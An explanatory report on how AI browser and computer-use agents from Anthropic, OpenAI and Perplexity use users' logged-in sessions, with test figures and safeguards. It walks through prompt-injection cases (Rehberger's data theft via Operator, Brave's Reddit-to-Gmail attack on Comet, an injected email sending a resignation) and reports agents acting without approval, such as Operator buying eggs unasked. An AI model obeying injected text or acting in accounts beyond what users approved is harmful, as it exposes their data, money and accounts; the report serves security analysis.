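# How AI Agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity Use Their Users' Logged-In Accounts

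## Passwords, sessions and Anthropic's first computer-use agent (October 2024)

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person would, by receiving pictures of the screen and returning mouse movements, clicks and typing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one available to outside developers in October 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Perplexity, an AI search company, released their own agents in 2025. People want these agents to order groceries, book flights and answer email, and most of those tasks require an account. Each company has had to decide who types the password, whose browser the agent works in, and what the agent may do there without asking.

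### What happens when a person signs in

When a user signs in with the right password, the website's server creates a random code, stores it with a record of who has signed in, and sends a copy to the browser. The browser returns the code with every later request, and the server looks it up to decide what that browser may do. MDN's *Session management*, a guide for web developers, calls this arrangement centralized. The code usually travels in a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser automatically attaches to each request. Until the cookie expires or the site stops accepting it, it takes the place of the password and any texted code used at sign-in, so the user has a logged-in session and sees no further password prompt. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), for many years the technical standard for cookies, gives the example of a cookie named SID with the value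 31d4d96e407aad42.

Anyone who holds the cookie can act as the user. Barth warned that encrypting a cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from copying it into another browser and using it there. NIST, the US standards agency, rates a hijacked session as damaging as a failure of the login itself in *B.6 Session Management*, part of its guidance on digital identity. The main limit on a stolen cookie is that it expires. Barth suggested two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session code, and many sites also ask for the password again before letting anyone change it.

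Barth described another weakness that matters for agents. A browser attaches a site's cookie to requests for that site even when another party caused them. A hostile page can therefore make a visitor's browser send the visitor's bank a request with a valid cookie. Barth called this ambient authority. The cookie identifies the user but does not record what the user wanted. NIST now tells sites to check each submitted form for an identifier that a forged request would lack. This check does not stop a misled agent, because the agent fills in the site's own form, which contains the identifier.

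### One permission or the whole account

The alternative to handing over a session is scoped, delegated access, in which the service issues a permission to the agent itself, limits it to specified actions or data, and lets the user revoke it without affecting their own login. Software normally obtains this permission through the service's API (application programming interface), a set of commands for programs. AI companies call a ready-made link of this kind a connector.

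Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a dentist's appointment in an email account that includes a calendar. With a read-only calendar permission, the agent can only list the events. At worst, the user gets a wrong answer or a stranger learns what is in the calendar. With the full webmail session, the agent can also search the mail, which helps if the dentist confirmed by email and nobody entered the appointment. But the same session lets it read every other message, send mail in the user's name, delete folders, and open the password-reset links that other websites send to that address. The mail server can't restrict the agent to finding the date, because it receives no information about the task.

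Prompt injection makes this difference dangerous. An attacker puts text in a web page, email or image, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. This can happen because a language model takes in the user's request and the contents of the page together. In the dentist example, the search results might include a stranger's email telling the assistant to forward the last month's mail to some address. An agent with the calendar permission couldn't forward anything, but one with the webmail session could, because its request would reach the server with a valid cookie. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) treats limiting the damage of a successful injection as being as important as preventing one, and tells developers to leave out the email client if the task doesn't involve sending email.

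An agent can do damage by mistake, without any attacker. *Developing a computer use model*, a research post that accompanied Anthropic's October 2024 release, describes two mistakes from the company's own demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally clicked something that stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In the other, it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Nothing important was at stake in either case, but a stray click in a webmail session can send a half-written draft. The model also works from separate screenshots instead of continuous video, so it can miss anything that appears only briefly, such as the "undo" button that some mail programs show for a few seconds after sending.

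### The developer supplies the computer

With Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), published on 22 October, the company released the feature as a public beta. There was no consumer app. Developers reached the model through Anthropic's API and had to provide everything else. The exchange runs in a loop, which Anthropic laid out in 2025 documentation that still covered the original version of the tool:

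1. The developer prepares a machine, normally a virtual one, and writes a program that can photograph its screen and control its mouse and keyboard.
2. The program sends the model the user's task and tells it that a computer is available.
3. The model requests an action, such as a screenshot, a click at a given pair of coordinates, or a string of text to type.
4. The program carries out the action on the machine and sends back the result.
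5. The model requests another action, and the cycle repeats until it answers in plain text or the program reaches a limit that the developer has set.

To click, the model has to work out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Anthropic trained it to count pixels because models without that skill have difficulty giving mouse commands.

The software developer Simon Willison tried the system on the day of release. Willison (2024) described the arrangement in a heading in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer". A single command started Anthropic's demonstration, a Linux desktop inside a container, which is a walled-off environment on the developer's own machine. Willison asked Claude to open a website and search it for pelicans, and Claude did so on the first try.

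The agent's access depends entirely on that computer. A browser in a freshly built container holds no cookies, so every website treats the agent as an anonymous visitor. If the developer signs that browser in to a mail account, or runs the loop on a laptop with a dozen open sessions, the agent can use those accounts too. The model and the API are the same in each case. The October 2024 release did not distinguish between what the agent was permitted to do in an account and what the computer could do there.

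### Why screens and not programming interfaces

Anthropic chose this approach so that Claude could use the software people already have. Until then, Anthropic wrote in the research post, developers had made tools fit the model by building a custom environment for each kind of task. It wanted to "make the model fit the tools" instead. Nearly every program has a screen, but an API is available only if the service's owner has built one and lets outsiders use it. The early results also suggested that the skill carries over from one program to another. Anthropic trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised at how quickly it generalized.

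The case for computer use has held up reasonably well. *Build production agents with computer use*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that took the feature out of beta, includes a testimonial from a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. The customer says its longest claims procedure fell from 32 minutes to 13 with the updated tool. Anthropic chose to publish this testimonial, but it does concern the relevant kind of software, which a person would otherwise have to operate by hand.

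This generality comes with broader permissions. An API can offer read-only access to a calendar, but an agent using the screen can see whatever the signed-in user would see and click any button the user could.

In 2024 the agent was also not very good. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web and desktop programs, it completed 14.9% of tasks when limited to 15 steps each, about twice the score of the next-best system. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, the technical report on the new models, gives a score of 22% with 50 steps, compared with 72.36% for people. On office software, the agent completed 7.7% of tasks in 15 steps. These scores don't measure how often a failure did damage, so they are weak evidence about safety, but they explain why Anthropic told developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

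Anthropic released it anyway because it judged that it was better to face the problems of computer use with this model than to first add the ability to a much more dangerous one. The company grades its models by AI Safety Level, a scale of how dangerous a model could be and how much protection it needs. The new Claude was at level 2, below the levels Anthropic reserves for catastrophic risks.

### The advice, and who had to follow it

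The model card listed four precautions: a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, internet access restricted to the domains the task requires, and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. The 2025 documentation was more specific. It advised giving the machine minimal privileges and included "account login information" in the sensitive data to withhold. It also advised having a person confirm any step with real consequences and anything that requires consent, such as making a payment or accepting a website's cookies or terms of service.

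These precautions differ in how well they protect a logged-in account. Isolation protects the developer's own files but not a mailbox open in the isolated browser. A list of allowed sites keeps the agent away from random hostile pages, but if the list includes the webmail site, the agent can still read any email a stranger sends. Withholding the login removes the danger but also rules out most of the useful tasks. Human confirmation, which Anthropic in 2026 called the single most effective measure against prompt injection, works only if the program pauses at the right moments and the person reads what is on the screen.

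Anthropic trained Claude to resist injected instructions and limited its willingness to create accounts or post on social media, the latter partly because of the coming US election. But Anthropic did not control the credentials. The developer decided whether to sign the machine in, which account to use and what confirmation to require. Anthropic asked developers to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent.

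Early reactions mixed delight with alarm. The Stack (2024) quoted Christofer Hoff, a security executive at the password manager LastPass, who called the feature "pretty amazing" but said the "security dork" part of his brain was screaming. James Walker, a vice-president at IBM, used a phone to have the agent collect the speakers and agenda of a New York conference, which took about ten minutes and used up Walker's usage allowance. Engadget's *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* (2024) ran under the line "What could go wrong?" Willison thought the security concerns "very obvious", and soon added an update reporting that the researcher Johann Rehberger had used a plain instruction on a web page to get the agent to download and run a file. Walker's experiment and Willison's pelican experiment used public pages, so no account was at risk. Rehberger's attack didn't need an account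 either, but it would have been worse if the agent had been logged in to one.

### What the documentation advises now

Anthropic's current guide for developers, *Computer use tool*, repeats all four precautions almost unchanged, including the advice to withhold login information. Classifiers, small programs that scan incoming screenshots for injected instructions, used to make Claude ask the user before continuing, but now make it check whether the instruction really came from the user. Developers can ask to have the classifiers turned off, and as of May 2026 they did not cover developers who had built their own version of the tool. The newer tool also lets the model request several actions at once, so Anthropic tells developers to place any human check before each action. Otherwise a purchase could go through in the middle of a batch.

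The same guide, Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, warns that logins raise the risk from prompt injection, but says that if the model must log in, the developer should write the username and password into the prompt between labelled tags. The 2025 version said the same. The advice is awkward because it puts the password in the model's input, where a successful injection might extract it, and a stolen password works for longer than a stolen session. Three months after Anthropic's release, OpenAI instead introduced takeover mode, in which the user types the password without the model observing.

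Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the guide to a companion tool for tasks that stay inside web pages, is more realistic. It says that if a task requires a logged-in session, the developer should create a dedicated account with few privileges and have a human check any action that changes the account. This recovers some of the benefit of scoped access because the account contains little, even though the cookie still opens all of it. A company can do this for an agent that files insurance claims, but it is little help to someone who wants help with their own inbox, because the messages are in their existing account.

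That case has since arisen in Anthropic's own products. *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for Anthropic's desktop app, says that Claude may use the screen when it has no connector or other tool for the job. Claude then works on the user's real desktop, in the applications the user has approved, and Anthropic warns that the protection differs from that of a sandbox. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

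## Operator and ChatGPT agent: users sign in to a browser run by OpenAI (January to July 2025)

On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a computer-use agent for the web, to American subscribers of its $200-a-month Pro plan. Anthropic had left developers to find a computer and decide which accounts to open on it, whereas OpenAI gave each user a remote browser that runs on OpenAI's machines and keeps its own cookies. Users could watch the browser working in a window next to the chat. Willison (2025), in *3 posts tagged “openai-operator”*, called Operator "much more of a product" than Anthropic's demonstration.

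The model behind Operator works in the same loop as Claude but was much better at computer tasks than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), it completed 38.1% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 22% for the best earlier system. It also completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which are mostly simple errands on live sites such as Amazon.

The remote browser started without cookies, so Operator couldn't reach the accounts the user was signed in to on their own laptop. To give it access to an account, the user had to sign in again inside OpenAI's browser.

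### One errand through a login

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler used Operator for a week soon after its release. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he wrote that he asked it to go into a Comcast internet account and look for a cheaper plan. It stopped about 30 seconds later because it had reached the sign-in page.

At this point OpenAI uses takeover mode, in which the user takes control of the remote browser, types the username and password into the website's own form, and hands control back. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the system captures no screenshots while the user has control, so the model never receives a picture of what the user typed. The website sends the session cookie to the remote browser, and the model's next screenshot shows the logged-in account.

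In about two minutes, Operator found a plan that was $13 a month cheaper than the $68 Fowler was paying, but it missed the minus sign and gave the price as $13 a month. When Fowler asked for the full price, it gave the right total and found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

OpenAI trained the model to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says the user's password is kept from the model because the model "doesn't need it, and it's safer if it never sees it." This reasoning is sound, and the approach avoids the weakness in Anthropic's advice to developers to put the password in the prompt, where the model can see it.

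### The account stays open

Takeover mode hides the user's password, but the agent can still use the account afterward. Once Fowler handed back control, Operator had free access to the Comcast account and began taking screenshots again. OpenAI keeps the screenshots until the user deletes the chat, and then for up to 90 days. A limited number of its staff and contractors may view them to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models.

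The login also outlasts the task. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a button that deletes all browsing data and signs the browser out of every site. If the user doesn't press it, each cookie lasts as long as the website allows. Someone who signs in to Comcast to check an internet bill may still be signed in a week later, when the agent is looking at recipes on an unvetted site. An instruction injected into the recipe site could then send the agent to the Comcast account.

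Willison was nervous about this default because users can easily forget to clear the cookies. He advised starting a fresh session for each task and wiping it right after any payment. OpenAI kept the cookies for convenience, which also has some merit. Fowler found Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations, and Willison's routine would add a login to every task.

An account may also contain things its owner has forgotten. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and signed it in to some grocery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Users are supposed to enter payment details themselves in takeover mode, but a saved card doesn't need to be entered. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got an alert from a credit card app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs on Instacart for $13.19,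 plus delivery, fees and a tip, although it had earlier found some for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the total as $31.43 and dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

Operator should have asked for confirmation first. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

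### Four safeguards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, explains how the company decided when the agent should stop and ask the user for confirmation. Staff sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. An agent shopping for shoes, for example, may search and fill the cart without asking, but must ask the user to confirm before it pays. It must also ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Rehberger, the researcher who had attacked Anthropic's agent in October, obtained Operator's hidden instructions, and Willison published extracts. The instructions told the model to ask for confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, and not to ask before intermediate steps.

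OpenAI added watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites such as email when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. It also trained the model to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers, share trading and decisions on job applications. A separate model, the prompt injection monitor, examines the screen and pauses the task if it finds what looks like an injected instruction.

The confirmation prompt's weakness is that it relies on the same model that is about to make a mistake to flag the action for approval. The monitor is a different model, so it doesn't share that weakness. Watch mode depends on the user, and it can detect whether someone is present but not whether they are paying attention. It also applied only to some sites, evidently not including Instacart, where Operator kept shopping after Fowler had left the room.

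### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI published test results for most of these safeguards. The tests were run on a model it replaced within months, but they show in unusual detail how often a consumer agent went wrong.

OpenAI tested how often the agent made mistakes by running it without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The agent made 13 errors, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were severe or hard to undo: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The rate in actual use could also differ, because OpenAI had to predict what people would ask the agent to do before anyone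 had used it.

OpenAI wrote that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. The model asked for confirmation in close to that share of cases, so the risk would fall that much only if users caught nearly every error they were shown. Someone glancing at a medication reminder could easily approve the wrong date.

The confirmation test used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The model asked for approval in 92% of the cases where it should have (its recall). A regular user will soon reach 20 actions that need approval. If misses are independent, the chance that the agent asks all 20 times is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, so the chance that it takes at least one action without asking is about 81%.

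In practice, missed checks probably cluster on particular tasks or sites. A model might always ask before sending an email but often fail to ask on one shop's unusual checkout page. Fewer users would then encounter a missed check, but those who did would encounter several. Most unapproved actions would also be what the user wanted, so the chance of harm is much smaller than the 81% chance of a missed check.

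OpenAI later measured the most serious actions separately. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), on the product that succeeded Operator in July, reports 100% recall for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. At 99.9%, the chance of at least one unapproved action among 20 falls to about 2%. If those scores carried over to real websites, they would largely answer Fowler's complaint, but they cover a narrower group of actions. Of the five serious mistakes in the first test, only the food order was plainly a financial transaction, and the medication reminder was neither a payment nor a message.

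To test resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model and could be scored automatically. With no safeguards, the model fell for 62% of them. Written instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and the final, specially trained model fell for 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

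This test is useful for comparing versions. The 23% doesn't estimate how often an attack on the open web would succeed, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, and a real attacker would look for new ones. The set is also so small that one scenario changes the score by three percentage points.

The monitor did better, catching 99% of 77 injection attempts taken from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break the system. It missed one borderline case, which Operator had resisted anyway. But the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, had been 79% before OpenAI added findings from one of those sessions, an update that took a day. This is good evidence that OpenAI could respond quickly to an attack it knew about, but weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

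The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, a user would see about 34 false alarms for every true one, and might well learn to click past them. Willison relayed an early example of a false alarm, in which Operator stopped to warn a user about a suspicious sentence. The sentence was the caption the user had requested for a meme.

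### What Rehberger got out of signed-in accounts

Rehberger paid for a month of Operator to see whether a hostile web page could make it reveal private data. Rehberger published the results in February 2025 in *ChatGPT Operator*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Text on a public page led the agent to open the settings of an account the user had signed in to, copy personal details, and enter them on a page Rehberger controlled. The agent exposed an email address, hidden from other members, from a test account on the forum Hacker News, and a home address and phone number from Booking.com. A similar attack worked with The Guardian's website.

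Rehberger did not need the passwords or cookies, because the agent was already signed in. The confirmation prompts didn't help much either, because they usually appeared when Operator was about to submit a form, and the data left the browser before any form was submitted. When Rehberger tried to make the agent change account settings, it nearly always stopped to ask, although on one early attempt it updated a GitHub status without asking. The safeguards therefore worked better against unwanted changes than against unwanted disclosure, which may be the greater harm for someone with a mailbox open.

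The monitor interrupted some of the tests. But when Rehberger waited a few days and tried again with refined versions, they often worked on the first attempt, which seems at odds with OpenAI's statement that it could update the monitor within hours. These were one person's demonstrations, and Rehberger said they weren't fully reliable. Without a count of failures, they show that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeded.

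Rehberger sent OpenAI the details and videos about three weeks before publishing the post on Embrace The Red. The demonstrations kept working for roughly two weeks and then stopped, and Rehberger never learned what OpenAI had changed. Rehberger expected people to find other ways around the defences, and advised users to keep Operator out of their main email account and create separate accounts for it where they could. The post also pointed out that OpenAI's staff could technically access the cookies, because the sessions run on the company's servers, though Rehberger offered no evidence that anyone had done so.

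### ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, its newer reasoning model, but kept the same monitor. In an addendum to its safety reports, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases where it should have, including all those involving financial transactions. The new model was susceptible to prompt injection in 20% of the 31 test scenarios, compared with 23% for the old model, a difference of about one scenario.

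On 17 July OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent kept the remote browser and takeover mode and added a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Gmail. OpenAI also opened it to far more people, offering it on the Plus and Team plans as well as Pro, and to business and education customers from 8 August, according to its release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

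The connectors introduced scoped access, but only for reading. The agent could use one to summarize an inbox or find a free slot in a calendar. OpenAI explained that to send a reply or book the slot, the agent would still ask the user to log in through the browser. A user who wanted it to answer a single email therefore had to open a full webmail session, which removed most of the protection the narrower permission offered.

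OpenAI acknowledged that the wider release and the extra tools made the agent riskier overall than Operator. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker couldn't extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user, and it restricted what the terminal could download. Watch mode now stayed on for the rest of a task once the agent was in an email or banking account.

OpenAI tested the new model beside both versions of Operator. Higher scores are better throughout.

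| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resists theft of data it would have to go and fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks before an action that needs approval | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

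The new model was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions but worse on every other test in the table. The drop from 75% to 67% matters most for logged-in accounts, because in that test the attacker wants data that the agent must first fetch, as it did from Rehberger's test accounts. The model on its own failed to resist the attack in a third of the cases.

These injection scores leave out the monitor, the confirmation prompts and watch mode, so an attacker facing the whole product would have succeeded less often. OpenAI also didn't say how many scenarios it used, and on a small set eight points could be two or three cases. It said the 91% for confirmations was an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were scoring errors. To check for accidental disclosure, OpenAI ran eight tasks by hand. The agent passed all eight, but an agent that failed such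 tasks a quarter of the time would still pass all eight about one time in ten.

US government testers found flaws that these tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws could have let a skilled attacker impersonate a user on the sites that user had logged in to, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

These numbers are all out of date. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that injections hidden in web pages, emails and files succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time against OpenAI's models of that summer, though on different tests. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its replacement, a cloud browser, could not sign in to websites when it launched, but OpenAI relaxed that restriction in August 2026 with a secure sign-in form.

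## Comet, Atlas and Claude in Chrome: agents inside the user's own browser (July 2025 to July 2026)

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant, on 9 July 2025, eight days before OpenAI turned Operator into ChatGPT agent. Comet's agent works in the browser on the user's own computer, where the user may already be signed in to an email account, a bank and several shops. In August, Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome), an extension that adds Claude to Google's browser. In October, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser for the Mac that it has since withdrawn.

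Users had to sign in separately for Operator, so they could at least see which account the agent had just gained access to. The new design removes that step. The agent can use any account the user is signed in to in the browser, unless a setting prevents it.

### What stays on the user's device

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical analysis of these browsers, explains how an agent can use an account without receiving its cookies. The model, which normally runs on the provider's servers, receives the contents of the page and sends back instructions. The browser carries them out and attaches the user's cookies to the resulting requests, as it would if the user had clicked.

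Comet divides its data and processing between the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes this division, based on an examination that the security firm Trail of Bits did for Perplexity before the launch. The user's machine holds the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while the servers host the chat and agent sessions. Perplexity says that it stores credentials "only in your device, never on Perplexity's servers" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). When someone asks the assistant a question, Comet sends the open tab and relevant browsing history to the servers, according to the news report *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*. Users can delete this data, and after 30 days Perplexity automatically deletes queries it classifies as personal.

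Keeping credentials on the device is an advantage over OpenAI's remote browser, which kept users' session cookies on the company's machines. But it doesn't limit what the agent can do in an account, and the assistant still reads any secrets shown in the open tab, such as a sign-in code in an email.

### Why the companies wanted existing sessions

Perplexity presents the agent as the user's representative. In November 2025, shortly before Amazon sued, Perplexity responded to its legal threat by writing that Comet could find and buy an item for a user already logged in to Amazon. It said the assistant works for the user, "not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon", and that companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI they choose.

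OpenAI stressed context in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), which described the browser as the place where a user's "work, tools, and context come together". OpenAI's help page, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, says the agent can work faster on many tasks if it uses sites where the user is already signed in, and can continue something the user has begun in a tab.

Anthropic wanted Claude in Chrome to reach software that has no connector. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, which announced the full release in August 2026, gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples, and says Claude can work in them "using your existing logins". Anthropic made much the same argument for computer use in 2024, but Claude in Chrome also has access to the user's logged-in sessions.

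All three also benefit from working across sites. Planning a trip might involve an airline, a hotel and a calendar, and Operator's users had to sign in to each separately. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, a summary of a November 2025 update, describes Comet taking data from one tab and switching to another. This is convenient, given how much Operator's pauses had annoyed Fowler, but it also means that text on one site can affect what the agent does on another.

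### Brave's finding and the earlier audit

Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported such a case to Perplexity 16 days after Comet's release. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib described a user who opens a Reddit discussion and asks Comet to summarize it. A stranger's comment in the discussion could make Comet read the user's email address in their Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in their Gmail, and post both on Reddit from the user's account. The attacker could then read them there and take over the Perplexity account.

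The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and the attacker didn't need a password. Comet's assistant needed only one page to summarize the discussion, but it could open the others because the user was signed in. Chaikin and Sahib asked whether a browser needs to be able to read and send email in order to summarize Reddit.

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July 2025, two days after receiving it, and made a first fix. Brave tested again the next day and found the fix incomplete. The problem appeared to be solved on 13 August, and Brave published its account on 20 August. In a later update, Brave said it had reported the problem again after further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

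Trail of Bits had demonstrated the same misuse of Gmail in April 2025, before Comet's release. It used four techniques to build several attacks, each of which caused the assistant to send the user's emails to an outside server after the user asked it to summarize a web page. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch." Brave's report doesn't show that any of those attacks still worked in July. But a request for a summary could still cause the assistant to open Gmail, so Perplexity had evidently not removed the access that made the attacks serious.

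Perplexity later published research on detecting injections and a defence called BrowseSafe. According to The Decoder, the company described agents in signed-in sessions as an "unexplored attack surface", although Trail of Bits had tested part of it for Perplexity months before. ICAI reports that the November update also made Comet pause for permission before logging in to a site, accessing a personal account or making a purchase. Researchers who catalogue agents' safety features reported in the AI Agent Index's *Comet* that they had not seen the browser ask for approval. The two accounts may describe different versions of Comet. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), contrasts Comet, which "proceeds autonomously once initiated", with ChatGPT agent, which has approval steps.

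Brave had a commercial interest. It was developing an agent for its own assistant, Leo, and found the flaw while comparing Comet with its own design. That interest doesn't make the finding less credible, since Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and Trail of Bits had obtained similar results while working for Perplexity. It is a better reason to be cautious about Brave's suggestion that browsers can fix the problem by separating the user's instructions from the contents of web pages. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on Brave's post, replied "If only it were that easy!", because a language model receives both as one stream of text. Willison expected that nobody, including Brave, could build an agentic browser extension safely.

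Brave's other proposals didn't depend on the model telling the two apart. It wanted browsers to have a person approve sensitive actions and to keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas.

### The limits in Atlas and Claude in Chrome

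OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's existing cookies and signs in to an account only with the user's specific approval. Without that approval, an injected instruction can't get the agent to read the user's email. The mode causes little inconvenience for tasks such as comparing public hotel prices, but for tasks that need an account, it brings back the sign-in step that Atlas was meant to remove.

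In logged-in mode, the agent paused on some sensitive sites, such as financial ones, to make sure the user was watching, much as Operator's watch mode did. It couldn't run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data, according to OpenAI's help text as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. The password restriction mattered because OpenAI invited new users to import saved passwords from their old browser. It made it harder for the agent to log in to more accounts, but it didn't limit what the agent could do in accounts that were already logged in, and it wouldn't have prevented Fowler's egg purchase.

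Anthropic relied more on site-by-site permissions. Its *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced a pilot for 1,000 Max plan subscribers, said users could grant or revoke Claude's access to particular websites. Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content or pirated content.

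Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies, so the user has to choose which accounts to log into there. This is probably the most dependable of Anthropic's precautions, because it still works when the model makes a mistake. But it takes some effort, and any account the user logs into there is as exposed as it would be in their usual profile.

Alongside the pilot, Anthropic published results from 123 test cases its staff had run, covering 29 attack scenarios. All the tests used an experimental autonomous mode in which Claude asked for confirmation less often. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email caused Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

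The 11.2% is the success rate of attacks, and most web pages contain none. Users who kept the default confirmations also had a chance to stop some of the harm. Willison (2025) still called the figure "a catastrophic failure rate" in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, and the risk from repeated attacks supports his alarm. If each attack had an independent 11.2% chance of success, an agent that met ten would have about a 70% chance of falling for at least one.

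The rates have since dropped sharply. Anthropic retired its original test in August 2026 because no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. On a harder test, with attacks from professional testers, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with the strongest safeguards of November 2025, compared with 17.6% without them. Safeguards from only nine months earlier therefore made little difference. With the current safeguards, the rate was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic rated the successful attacks low in severity. These are very good results, but the Opus 4.5 figures show that defences can do much worse against attacks their developers haven't yet seen.

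Anthropic has loosened some limits as the scores improved. Claude used to stay out of financial sites but now asks for permission to enter them, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. In the standard side panel, it approves actions by default if an automatic check finds them safe. Users of the password manager 1Password can let it fill in a login without showing Claude the password. On the same help page, Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, process medical information or access work accounts with sensitive company data. The internal dashboards and vendor portals mentioned in Anthropic's announcement may well contain such data.

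### Watching the agent

Willison's more basic objection, on the day Atlas was released, was that its main defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch what agent mode is doing at all times". An agent saves little time if someone has to watch it work. He had already argued, about Claude for Chrome, that ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to make good decisions about these risks.

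The next day, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, published an account of the other defences, including systems for quickly identifying and blocking new attacks. Willison liked these systems because OpenAI could watch for attacks across all its users at once, but he noted that the first people a new attack reached could still be harmed.

OpenAI tried to find those attacks first. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacking model uses the result to revise the injection, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, makes it better at finding attacks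 that work. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist them.

In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email in the user's mailbox caused it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI said that its system had found attack strategies that its human testers and outside reports had missed, and that it had already given all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks. OpenAI had an advantage in this search because it could see the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers can't. It published no success rates from before and after the training, so the improvement is hard to judge.

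OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It recommended that users give narrow instructions, read each confirmation request carefully, and use logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account. Automated testing can reduce the number of attacks users have to catch, but OpenAI still relied on users to catch some.

### The rule that keeps websites apart

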